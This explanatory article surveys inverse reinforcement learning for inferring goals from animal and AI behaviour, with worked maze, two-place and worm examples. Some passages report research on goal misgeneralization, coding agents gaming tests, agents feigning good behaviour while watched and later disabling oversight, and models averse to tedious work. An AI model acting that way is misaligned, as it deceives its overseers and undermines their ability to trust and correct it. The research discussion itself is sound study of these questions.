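# Inferring the goals of animals and of AI agents from their behaviour

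## Inferring goals from behaviour: the basic ideas

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour means working out what it is acting to bring about from a record of what it does. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions: a worm, a mouse, a person, a program that plays chess. Behavioural neuroscientists face this problem with animals, which cannot describe their motives. AI researchers face it with trained systems, because training shapes a system's behaviour without anyone writing a goal into it. Both groups use much of the same mathematics, most of it from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

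### Measuring what an animal does

Ethology is the study of how animals behave in natural conditions. For most of its history, it relied on people watching animals and filling in scoring sheets. Computational ethology uses cameras and machine learning instead. In *Promises and challenges of human computational ethology*, Mobbs, Wise and colleagues (2021) define the field as one that links automatic measurements of natural behaviour to the animal's motives and brain activity.

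Software first finds the animal in each video frame, and then its nose, ears and limbs. A second program divides the sequence of coordinates into recurring units such as grooming or rearing. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and Behroozi (2026), in *The impact of machine learning on ethological neuroscience*, report that scoring that took weeks by hand now takes hours, and that researchers can align the results with brain recordings. In freely moving mice, for example, changes in behavioural state coincide with shifts in cortical activity. The measurement still depends on the analyst's choices, since different programs divide the same recording into different units.

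Tracking gives the positions and movements of a mouse. Getting from there to a goal takes a model of how goals produce choices.

### A thirsty mouse at a junction

A thirsty mouse is in a maze with one junction. The right arm leads to a water port, the left arm is a dead end, and the trial ends when the mouse drinks. The *state* is the mouse's position, and an *action* is a move from that position. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions, such as junction, left, dead end, back, junction, right, water. The mouse's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as 85 per cent right and 15 per cent left at the junction.

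A *reward function* assigns the modelled mouse a numerical reward for each state or action. Here the reward could be 10 for the move that reaches the port and 0 for every other move. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the *discount factor*, β, sets how much less. With β = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its size and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the modelled agent expects from that state onward.

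Turning right at the junction is then worth 10. Turning left costs the mouse two steps, into the dead end and back, so it is worth 0.81 times the value of standing at the junction. A mouse that always took the best action would never turn left. Real animals do, and a model of real data has to allow for it. The usual device is the soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more likely but never certain:

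π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking that action and carrying on from wherever it leads. Two equations define Q:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

The term r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. V is the value of a state, a smoothed version of the Q of the best action available there. Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the two equations in turn until the values stop changing. For the mouse at the junction, Q settles at 10 for turning right and about 8.2 for turning left, so the mouse turns right 85 per cent of the time. If the reward is 5 instead of 10, it turns right 64 per cent of the time.

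Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that the two fields interpret it differently. In the economists' interpretation, the mouse always takes the option that is best for it at that moment, but the observer doesn't know about some of the things that make an option good, such as a smell from the left arm. In the computer scientists' interpretation, the mouse has a built-in preference for mixing its actions. Both interpretations predict the same percentages, so a good fit does not show which is true of the mouse.

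The full formula also divides Q by a noise parameter, which is set to 1 here. A fitted reward of 10 for one mouse and 5 for another may therefore mean that the first mouse was thirstier, or only that it chose more consistently.

### Running the calculation backwards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an observed policy and looks for a reward function that would make it a good one. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They meant it for teaching machines a skill from demonstrations and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

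Suppose the mouse came to the junction 100 times and turned right on 85 of them. The analyst assumes that only the port carries a reward, tries different sizes for it, and keeps the size that makes those choices most probable, which is close to 10. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about where the reward lies, because a smaller reward at the port, combined with a penalty for the dead end, could fit the 85 per cent equally well.

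Studies of real animals do the same on a larger scale. *NeuRL* (2022) assumes that rats choose soft-optimally, recovers a reward function from their behaviour, and then trains a decoder to estimate that reward from the firing of the rats' neurons. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) studies mice that moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a labyrinth of 127 positions, one of which held water.

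IRL is useful because it can predict behaviour in conditions nobody has recorded. A table of the mouse's turns is enough to describe its behaviour, and estimating such a table (imitation learning) needs no assumption about rewards. But if the water moves to the left arm, the table still predicts a right turn, while a reward for water, together with the new map, predicts that a mouse that knows about the move will turn left. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effect of a lower tax.

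Such a forecast is only as accurate as its model of how the animal chooses, and it would fail for a mouse that turns right from habit. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) are fairly pessimistic about using IRL to recover the brain's own rewards. They judge that it works only for small sets of states, and under assumptions that probably do not hold.

### Three meanings of "the goal"

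People use "the goal" of an agent to mean at least three things. The *rewarded outcome* is whatever earned the agent reward while it learned or, over evolutionary time, helped its ancestors leave offspring. The *internal goal* is something represented inside the agent that steers its actions. The *fitted goal* is the reward function that best summarises the agent's behaviour, which is what IRL returns. The three tend to match in a familiar environment, so they are easy to confuse.

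Evolution favoured drinking in mice because their bodies need water, but from moment to moment a thirsty mouse is steered by neurons that respond to thirst. Some of these neurons are in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that senses how concentrated the blood is. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how switching them on with light makes an animal drink at once. The animal seems to find the stimulation unpleasant and to drink to end it.

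The thirst neurons quieten before the body absorbs any water. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but does not rehydrate. The neurons still quietened rapidly, in proportion to the amount drunk, and stayed quiet for tens of minutes. Water passing through the mouth triggered this response; licking or swallowing alone was not enough. The effect faded with repeated sham drinking, which indicates that the animals had learned to treat water in the mouth as a sign that rehydration would follow. Even a cold metal spout can relieve thirst, according to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*.

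An analyst who watched only the first sham session would fit a reward function that places reward at the spout, and that would be a fair summary of the behaviour. But the spout no longer supplied the rewarded outcome, water for the body, and the internal goal looks more like quieting the thirst neurons by any means that works.

The same split appears in a trained AI agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still navigated the maze competently, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The fitted goal was therefore the corner rather than the rewarded outcome, the cheese, though nobody could have told the two apart in the training mazes.

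Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then looked for the internal goal. They ran a network trained with cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five area of that corner in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It missed the cheese in more than a quarter of them. Three distances, including the distance from the point of choice to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. This agent is therefore best described as having a mixture of two goals whose balance depends on the maze.

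In one layer of the agent's network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values, in one of those channels, often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze instead. The network thus held a usable representation of the cheese's position, even though the agent often went elsewhere.

Reward may be none of these things to the agent. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner, who also worked on the maze network, uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can't do both. Training could produce such an agent, but an agent that seeks only cheese would earn the same reward in the training mazes.

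Writers on language models often switch from one meaning to another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a literal view, in which an AI system's preferences are whatever training reinforced, and a metaphorical view, in which they are a compact description of its stable choices. The two views can also imply different preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, including an aversion to tedious work, although developers train them to be helpful assistants. Many of the models also preferred abstract reflection to troubleshooting, despite heavy training on code. These preferences seem well supported as fitted goals, but choices alone cannot settle whether anything inside the models corresponds to them.

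### Why anyone wants to know an AI agent's goal

The practical reason to infer an agent's goals is to predict what it will do in situations where it has not been tested. Developers can test an AI agent in only a small share of the situations it will meet, and nobody can safely stage some situations, such as a real chance to escape human control.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a good record in the tested situations reveals less about an agent's goals than it seems to. A coding agent that games its tests during training by writing in the expected answers may want a high score in any setting, may have learned a bundle of narrow tricks that worked on the training tasks, or may want power in the long run and be playing along until its release. All three agents behave the same way during training. After release, the one with the narrow tricks is unlikely to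 carry out an ambitious new plan, while the one that wants power may try to disable people's means of overseeing it. The argument assumes idealised agents that are all equally good at earning reward, and real agents don't fit this picture as neatly, but it explains why a list of observed misdeeds is a poor substitute for knowing the motive.

Some researchers want a counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for this purpose. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes using a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct its implicit "constitution", the principles it acts as if it followed.

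### Where animals and AI agents differ

An AI agent's developers have the code that computed its reward and the data it learned from, though outsiders often do not. Developers can also retrain the agent under changed conditions. Langosco and colleagues retrained theirs with the cheese appearing in a larger and larger part of the maze. The agent went to the cheese more often, but kept relying on location until that part was quite large. For an animal, even the rewarded outcome must partly be inferred, because the experimenter controls the water but the animal's brain computes the reward. Mineault and colleagues explain that this is hard because animal rewards have many components, shrink as the need is met, and change over a lifetime.

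Anyone who has an AI agent's network can also inspect its internals. A neuroscientist records from a sample of neurons, whereas Mini and colleagues could read and overwrite every number in their agent's network. But being able to read these numbers is not enough to understand the network. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must have been tracking the cheese as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends combining evidence from behaviour and internal activity, partly because an agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability.

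Researchers can copy an AI agent and run it again from exactly the same starting point, which allows cleaner comparisons than anyone can make on a single living brain. A mouse drinks, tires and learns, so its second trial never repeats its first. Mini and colleagues used this repeatability in 200 mazes, replacing the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

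The last difference makes the researcher's task harder with AI: language models learn from public text that includes descriptions of the tests researchers give to AI systems, whereas a mouse has no idea what a maze experiment is for. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers agents that want influence after release and therefore behave well for as long as they think developers are watching. Developers can stage opportunities to misbehave, but these expose such an agent only if the agent cannot tell them from real ones.

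## Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

The estimate of about 10 for the reward at the thirsty mouse's water port depended on an assumption about where the reward was, and another thousand trials would not have ruled out the alternatives. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine its value. A reward function is usually not identifiable from behaviour in a single environment. Some of the resulting ambiguities are harmless, but others lead to different predictions about what the animal will do next.

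### Zero rewards, added constants and changes of scale

The simplest case is an agent that always takes the best action open to it. Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL, gave a test for whether a reward function could explain such an agent's policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as an inequality that must hold in every state and for every action a:

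(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for being in each state, and β is the discount factor. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a gives them when the agent takes action a. The term (I − βP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

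A reward of zero everywhere passes this test in every environment, because it makes all actions equally good. Further experiments therefore cannot rule it out. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing, among the rewards that pass, the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This gives a usable answer, but the rule itself does not come from the data. The soft-optimal model has less trouble with the zero reward, because a soft-optimal agent without rewards would choose in a particular, aimless way, which the observed percentages can usually rule out.

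In tasks that go on indefinitely, adding the same number to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, since the agent collects the extra whatever it does. In the junction maze, however, drinking ends the trial, so a bonus for every step would give the mouse a reason to delay drinking. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes no difference to an agent that always acts optimally. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. For a soft-optimal agent, the analyst must know the noise parameter to recover the scale of the rewards.

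### Two places and a door

A more troublesome ambiguity comes from moving reward from one step to another. An animal lives in two places, A and B, with a door between them. At each step it either stays where it is or goes through the door. Its discount factor is 0.5, it chooses soft-optimally, and the noise parameter is 1. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Place and action | Table 1 | Table 2 |
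|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| In A, go to B | 1 | 2 |
| In B, stay | 1 | 0 |
| In B, leave for A | 0 | −2 |

Under table 1, the animal gets a reward for going to B and another for each step it stays there. Under table 2, it gets a larger reward for entering B, none for being there, and a penalty for leaving.

With table 1, the animal has the same two options in both places. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends in B, and the other gives 0 and ends in A. A and B therefore have the same value, about 2.63, so the two actions differ only by the immediate reward of 1. The animal picks the better one with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent.

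With table 2, A is still worth 2.63 but B is worth only 0.63. Going from A to B is worth 2 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 2.31, and staying in A is worth 0.5 × 2.63 = 1.31, so the difference is again 1. In B, staying is worth 0.31 and leaving is worth −0.69, which is also a difference of 1. Under both tables, the animal therefore chooses B 73 per cent of the time, whether it starts in A or B. An observer could not learn from these choices which table was right, however long they watched.

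The general recipe is called *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for every move from s to s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Table 2 is table 1 with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. A move that ends in B has 0.5 × 2 = 1 added to its reward, and a move that starts in B has 2 subtracted. Along any trajectory, after discounting, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for starting the next move from it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the animal does next.

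Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how far the ambiguity extends for a soft-optimal agent when rewards depend on the state and the action. The analyst can pick any value function v whatsoever, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The two-place world has four rewards, but the behaviour supplies only two independent percentages, so two numbers remain undetermined. One is the harmless added constant, and the other is how much more B is worth than A. Behaviour shows how good an action is in total, but not how much of that comes from immediate reward and how much from expected later reward. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods implicitly resolve this ambiguity by treating v as constant, which amounts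 to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

Now suppose the experimenter locks the door while the animal is in A. "Go" becomes a push at the door, but each action keeps its reward. Both actions now leave the animal in A, so only their immediate rewards affect the choice. The rewards in Table 1 give pushing an advantage of 1, which predicts a push on 73 per cent of steps. Those in Table 2 give it an advantage of 2, which predicts 88 per cent. Other potentials give different predictions, such as 27 per cent when Φ(B) = −4.

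Locking the door separates reward functions that observation could not. This works only after the animal learns the door is locked, because an animal that still expected it to open would push 73 per cent of the time under either reward function. An analyst who is unsure what the animal believes has to estimate its beliefs and rewards together.

### Exchanging goals for reasoning errors

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the animal turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns R into a policy, including any shortcuts and biases. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

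For any policy and reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Reversing both the planner p and the reward function R creates an especially awkward case. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two reversals cancel. A rational mouse that likes B therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational mouse that hates B and consistently works against its own interests. No environment would distinguish the two mice, and even if the door were locked, both would push equally often.

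Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so the anti-rational mouse is about as simple as the rational one. Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Another has no rewards at all and a planner that always produces the observed behaviour.

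The explanation people would call reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant large number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A reasonable explanation would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that this explanation is longer as a conjecture backed by examples. Their results on simplicity also depend on using a programming language that can express operations such as flipping a sign in a short piece of code, as ordinary languages can.

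The rational and the anti-rational mouse do the same thing everywhere, so the difference between them does not matter for forecasting choices. It matters to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind machines that infer people's preferences in order to serve them. They conclude that such a machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. People make them constantly when they judge one another, and often agree. An analyst who puts a reward at the water port makes one too, by assuming that a water-deprived mouse walking to the port is trying to drink rather than failing to avoid water.

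Such assumptions could come from knowledge of evolution, since behaviour that looks irrational now may have made sense in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea but doubt it would work for people, partly because human goals differ from what evolution selected for.

### What each decision model can distinguish

Most analysts assume one of three planners. An *optimal* agent takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent sometimes takes worse ones, but values each action as though it would act perfectly from the next step on. A *soft-optimal* agent, also called the maximal causal entropy model, takes into account that its later actions will vary when it values an action.

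*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves what unlimited data would reveal about the reward function under each assumption. An optimal agent's behaviour reveals at most which actions are best in each state, so every reward function that makes the same actions best fits equally well. The two noisy models reveal more, because how often the agent chooses each action also shows how much better one action is than another. Two ambiguities remain under these models. One is potential shaping, and the other arises when rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

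If a lever delivers food on half of all presses, a press is worth 0.5 on average whether the reward is 1 for food and 0 for no food, or 0 for food and 1 for no food. A researcher who fits a reward function to behaviour at this lever therefore cannot tell whether the animal wants food or wants the lever to fail. If the experimenter resets the lever to deliver food on 90 per cent of presses, a press is worth 0.9 under the first reward function and 0.1 under the second.

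Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity can badly damage forecasts. If an action's effects change, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The locked door would be such a case if rewards depended on outcomes. While the door was open, pushing it never left the animal in A, so the animal's behaviour gave no information about how much it valued that outcome.

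Neither ambiguity matters if the environment stays the same. Two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, shifts between outcomes that keep the average the same, and a change of scale. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude from this, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a fit with the correct noisy model always recovers the right ranking. Tables 1 and 2 give different reasons for the animal going to B, but while the door works, they rank any two ways of behaving in the same order.

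### When the assumed model is wrong

That guarantee holds only if the decision model is correct, and a model of a real animal never quite is. This mismatch is called *misspecification*. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which mismatches each decision model can tolerate.

The optimal model tolerates no error about how the agent chooses its actions. If the analyst only wants to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann-rational model is much more forgiving. It gives the right answer for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. A mouse that keeps turning right from habit after the water has moved breaks even that condition. If the analyst wants the full ranking of policies, both noisy models tolerate only a wrong noise parameter.

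Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are worse. Under any of the usual models, either error means that the inferred reward may not even have the same best policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since analysts tend to choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. They presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work.

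Answering this question requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because Tables 1 and 2 have quite different entries but rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same entries but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the ambiguities before comparing. They replace each reward function with the version that has the smallest entries overall, among all those that potential shaping and shifts between outcomes can produce, and scale it to a standard size. The resulting distance runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies the same way. Using this measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

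Suppose that, in the two-place world, table 1 is the animal's true reward function and its discount factor is 0.49, but the analyst assumes 0.5. The animal still goes to B 73 per cent of the time, because both places have the same value under table 1 and the discount factor does not affect its choice. The analyst can fit this behaviour with any potential, including Φ(B) = −200, which gives rewards of 0 for staying in A, −99 for going to B, 101 for staying in B and 200 for leaving it. An animal with these rewards would go to B 73 per cent of the time with a discount factor of 0.5, but only 27 per cent with the true factor of 0.49. The error of 0.01 in the discount factor has made the inferred goal the reverse of the true one, at a distance of 1.

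No sensible analyst would choose that table, since it uses rewards in the hundreds to explain a preference worth 1. The theorems cover every reward function the analyst is willing to consider, including the worst, so narrowing the candidates helps. For example, if the analyst considers only functions that reward exactly one move, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong decision models can produce large errors but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

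Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. Much behavioural research indicates that people instead discount hyperbolically, with early delays reducing the value proportionally more than later ones.

### Assuming that only the state matters

Researchers often narrow the candidates by assuming that reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell assumed this in their original analysis, as do some researchers who fit reward functions to the behaviour of mice in mazes. In the two-place world, this assumption leaves only one reward function, apart from an added constant, in which being in A is worth 0 and being in B is worth 2. Setting Φ(B) = −2 in table 1 gives this reward function.

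The answer is unique, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it is true. When the door is locked, pushing and staying both leave the animal in A, so this answer implies that the animal is indifferent and pushes 50 per cent of the time. If table 1 were correct, the analyst would predict 50 per cent but observe 73. Actions often do carry rewards or penalties of their own; pushing a door, for instance, takes effort.

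Data can sometimes refute the assumption. In the two-place world, a reward for being in B gives an animal in A as much reason to go there as it gives an animal in B to stay, so the two percentages have to match. If an animal went to B 73 per cent of the time but stayed there only 60 per cent of the time, no state-only reward function would fit its behaviour exactly. When the percentages match, though, tables 1 and 2 fit just as well.

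Cao and colleagues also work out when the assumption is enough to identify the reward. It is not enough in a maze where the animal must move at every step and the positions alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The analyst can add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1/β from the reward of every black square without changing the behaviour.

### Choosing the environments

Experimenters may learn more about an agent's goals by changing its environment than by only watching it. Amin and Singh show that if an experimenter has complete freedom to decide where each action leads, a short series of environments is enough to identify the reward of every state as precisely as one likes, up to an added constant and a change of scale.

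Their procedure resembles the way economists measure preferences with lotteries. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between remaining in one state and remaining in another. For each of the other states, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay there or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α from one environment to the next until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70 per cent of the way from the worst to the best. The experimenter can test all the states at the same time, so halving the remaining error takes only about one more environment.

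The result requires the agent to act optimally in every environment, and so to know how each one works. The agent's reward must depend only on the state and must not change over time. A thirsty mouse would not meet the requirement of a fixed reward, because water becomes less rewarding as it drinks. The reward must also differ between states, because a constant reward is compatible with any behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make any action lead to any state, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic.

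They therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. The agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred reward for any square averaged more than 5, even in the best of many attempts. The experimenter then used a series of mazes, each time picking the one likely to rule out the most remaining reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27. After 25 randomly built mazes, it averaged 0.97, which the chosen mazes had reached after 16.

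Inferring the rewards of a soft-optimal agent takes far fewer environments, because the percentage of the time it chooses each action already shows how strong each preference is. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, even when the reward depends on actions. The agent must have the same rewards in both, and the environments must differ enough in the effects of actions or in their discount factors. The two-place world with the door open and then locked meets this requirement. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the measured percentages become large errors in the inferred rewards.

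### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Fully identifying an agent's goal is not always enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs about how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind study this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), taking the goal as known. They assume that an AI agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and chooses whatever is best according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

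Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and whose goal is for patients to recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 per cent of patients naturally have it at a certain level. A hospital wants to use the system for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything anyone has observed. In one, treatment 1 would help 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 only 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 0 would help 80 per cent and treatment 1 only 40 per cent. An observer cannot know which model the system has, and therefore which treatment it will choose.

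Behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Among the 40 per cent of patients who naturally have that blood pressure, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond at that blood pressure, so the system might believe anything about them, which could add or subtract up to 0.6. The advantage it attributes to treatment 1 must therefore be between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90 per cent of patients naturally had that blood pressure, the unknown part would be at most 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 would rule out treatment 0.

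Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision by an agent after someone fixes part of the environment at a particular value. The condition is easier to meet if that value was common in the observed data, and observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

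No amount of observation can settle some questions about what an agent intends. On one definition, an AI is fair to a person if it expects the same outcome for them as it would if they had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of an AI's decisions can show whether it intends to be fair in this sense, because every record is compatible with both a perfectly fair agent and a very unfair one.

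The bounds also widen when the agent's real goal may differ from the one people measured. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure counts a patient as healthy. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two are related, it falls to −1, the minimum, and the system's past behaviour no longer limits what it might do.

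## Worms on a temperature gradient: choosing what the animal can sense

Before fitting a reward function to a real animal, an analyst has to decide what counts as a state. In the junction maze, the state was the mouse's position, which is reasonable because mice can learn their way around. A worm on a plate of jelly has no map of the plate, so a reward function defined over places would explain its behaviour using information the worm doesn't have.

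The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and remembers the temperature at which it has been living. On a plate that is warmer at one end, worms that had food at that temperature tend to return to it, while worms that starved at it tend to spread out. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to find out how the worms do this. To their knowledge, nobody had used IRL on a freely moving animal before.

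The researchers raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, and put 80 to 150 at a time in the middle of a plate without food. The plates ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C, so the familiar temperature was at the warm end, in the middle or at the cold end. A camera tracked the worms for 60 minutes. Fed worms gathered around 20°C on all three types of plate, while starved worms dispersed through the colder regions and avoided the warm ones.

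Yamaguchi and colleagues described a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature T and its rate of change, dT. They included dT because earlier recordings had shown that a pair of temperature-sensing neurons in the worm's head, called AFD, respond to changes in temperature. They left out the worm's location because the worm cannot perceive it.

### Separating drift from control

A crawling worm tends to keep going in the same direction, and an analyst who ignored this would mistake that tendency for pursuit of a goal. The model therefore includes *passive dynamics*, p(s′|s), which give the probability of each next state s′ if the worm does nothing to control its course. In that case dT stays roughly the same and the temperature changes by the corresponding amount, with random noise in both.

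The modelled worm can depart from this drift to reach better states, but it pays a cost that grows with the difference between its actual probabilities and the passive ones. The policy that best balances reward against this cost is:

π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp v(s′) / Σₛ″ p(s″|s) exp v(s″)

Here v(s′) is the value of the next state, and the sum only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose drift alone would take the worm to either of two states equally often. If the value of one state is higher by 1, the worm enters that state 73 per cent of the time.

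To estimate v, Yamaguchi and colleagues divided the possible combinations of T and dT into a grid and looked for the value in each cell that made the recorded movements most probable. Some cells contained little data, so they added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring cells, on the assumption that animals act similarly in similar states. They chose the penalty's strength by dividing the data into nine parts, fitting the model to eight and checking how probable the fitted model made the ninth, a measure called *held-out likelihood*.

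The reward then follows from the value:

r(s) = v(s) − log Σₛ′ p(s′|s) exp v(s′)

This gives a single reward function, unlike in the two-place world, where potential shaping allowed many. The result rests on the assumptions that reward depends only on the state, that future rewards count in full and that the analyst knows the drift. An error in the assumed drift would cause errors in the fitted values.

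A grid is practical because there are only two variables, and each additional one would multiply the number of cells to fill. Later work on mice has a related limit. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) presents a method that handles continuous movement, but checks its inferred rewards only in experiments with discrete states, because the value function is too hard to compute when states are continuous.

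Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran a *recovery test*, in which they simulated worms with a known value function and checked whether their method could recover it. The smoothness penalty reduced the error on fresh simulated data by 88.1 per cent. But the simulated worms followed the assumed model exactly, so the test could not show how the method performs when real worms deviate from that model.

### What the fit found

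For fed worms, the fitted value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C, the value was higher when the worm was warming up, and above 20°C, it was higher when the worm was cooling down. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this pattern *directed migration*. They compare it to a controller that uses both the distance from a target and the speed of approach, which is more refined than a thermostat that only switches between heating and cooling.

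Values were also relatively high wherever the temperature was steady, even far from 20°C. Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret this as *isothermal migration*, a known habit of crawling along a line of constant temperature. However, a worm that has stopped also experiences a steady temperature, and the two cases cannot be distinguished because the state does not include the worm's location. Worms without AFD neurons provide some support for the interpretation, since their fitted values showed no preference for steady temperatures. According to the review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, removing AFD on both sides abolishes isothermal tracking.

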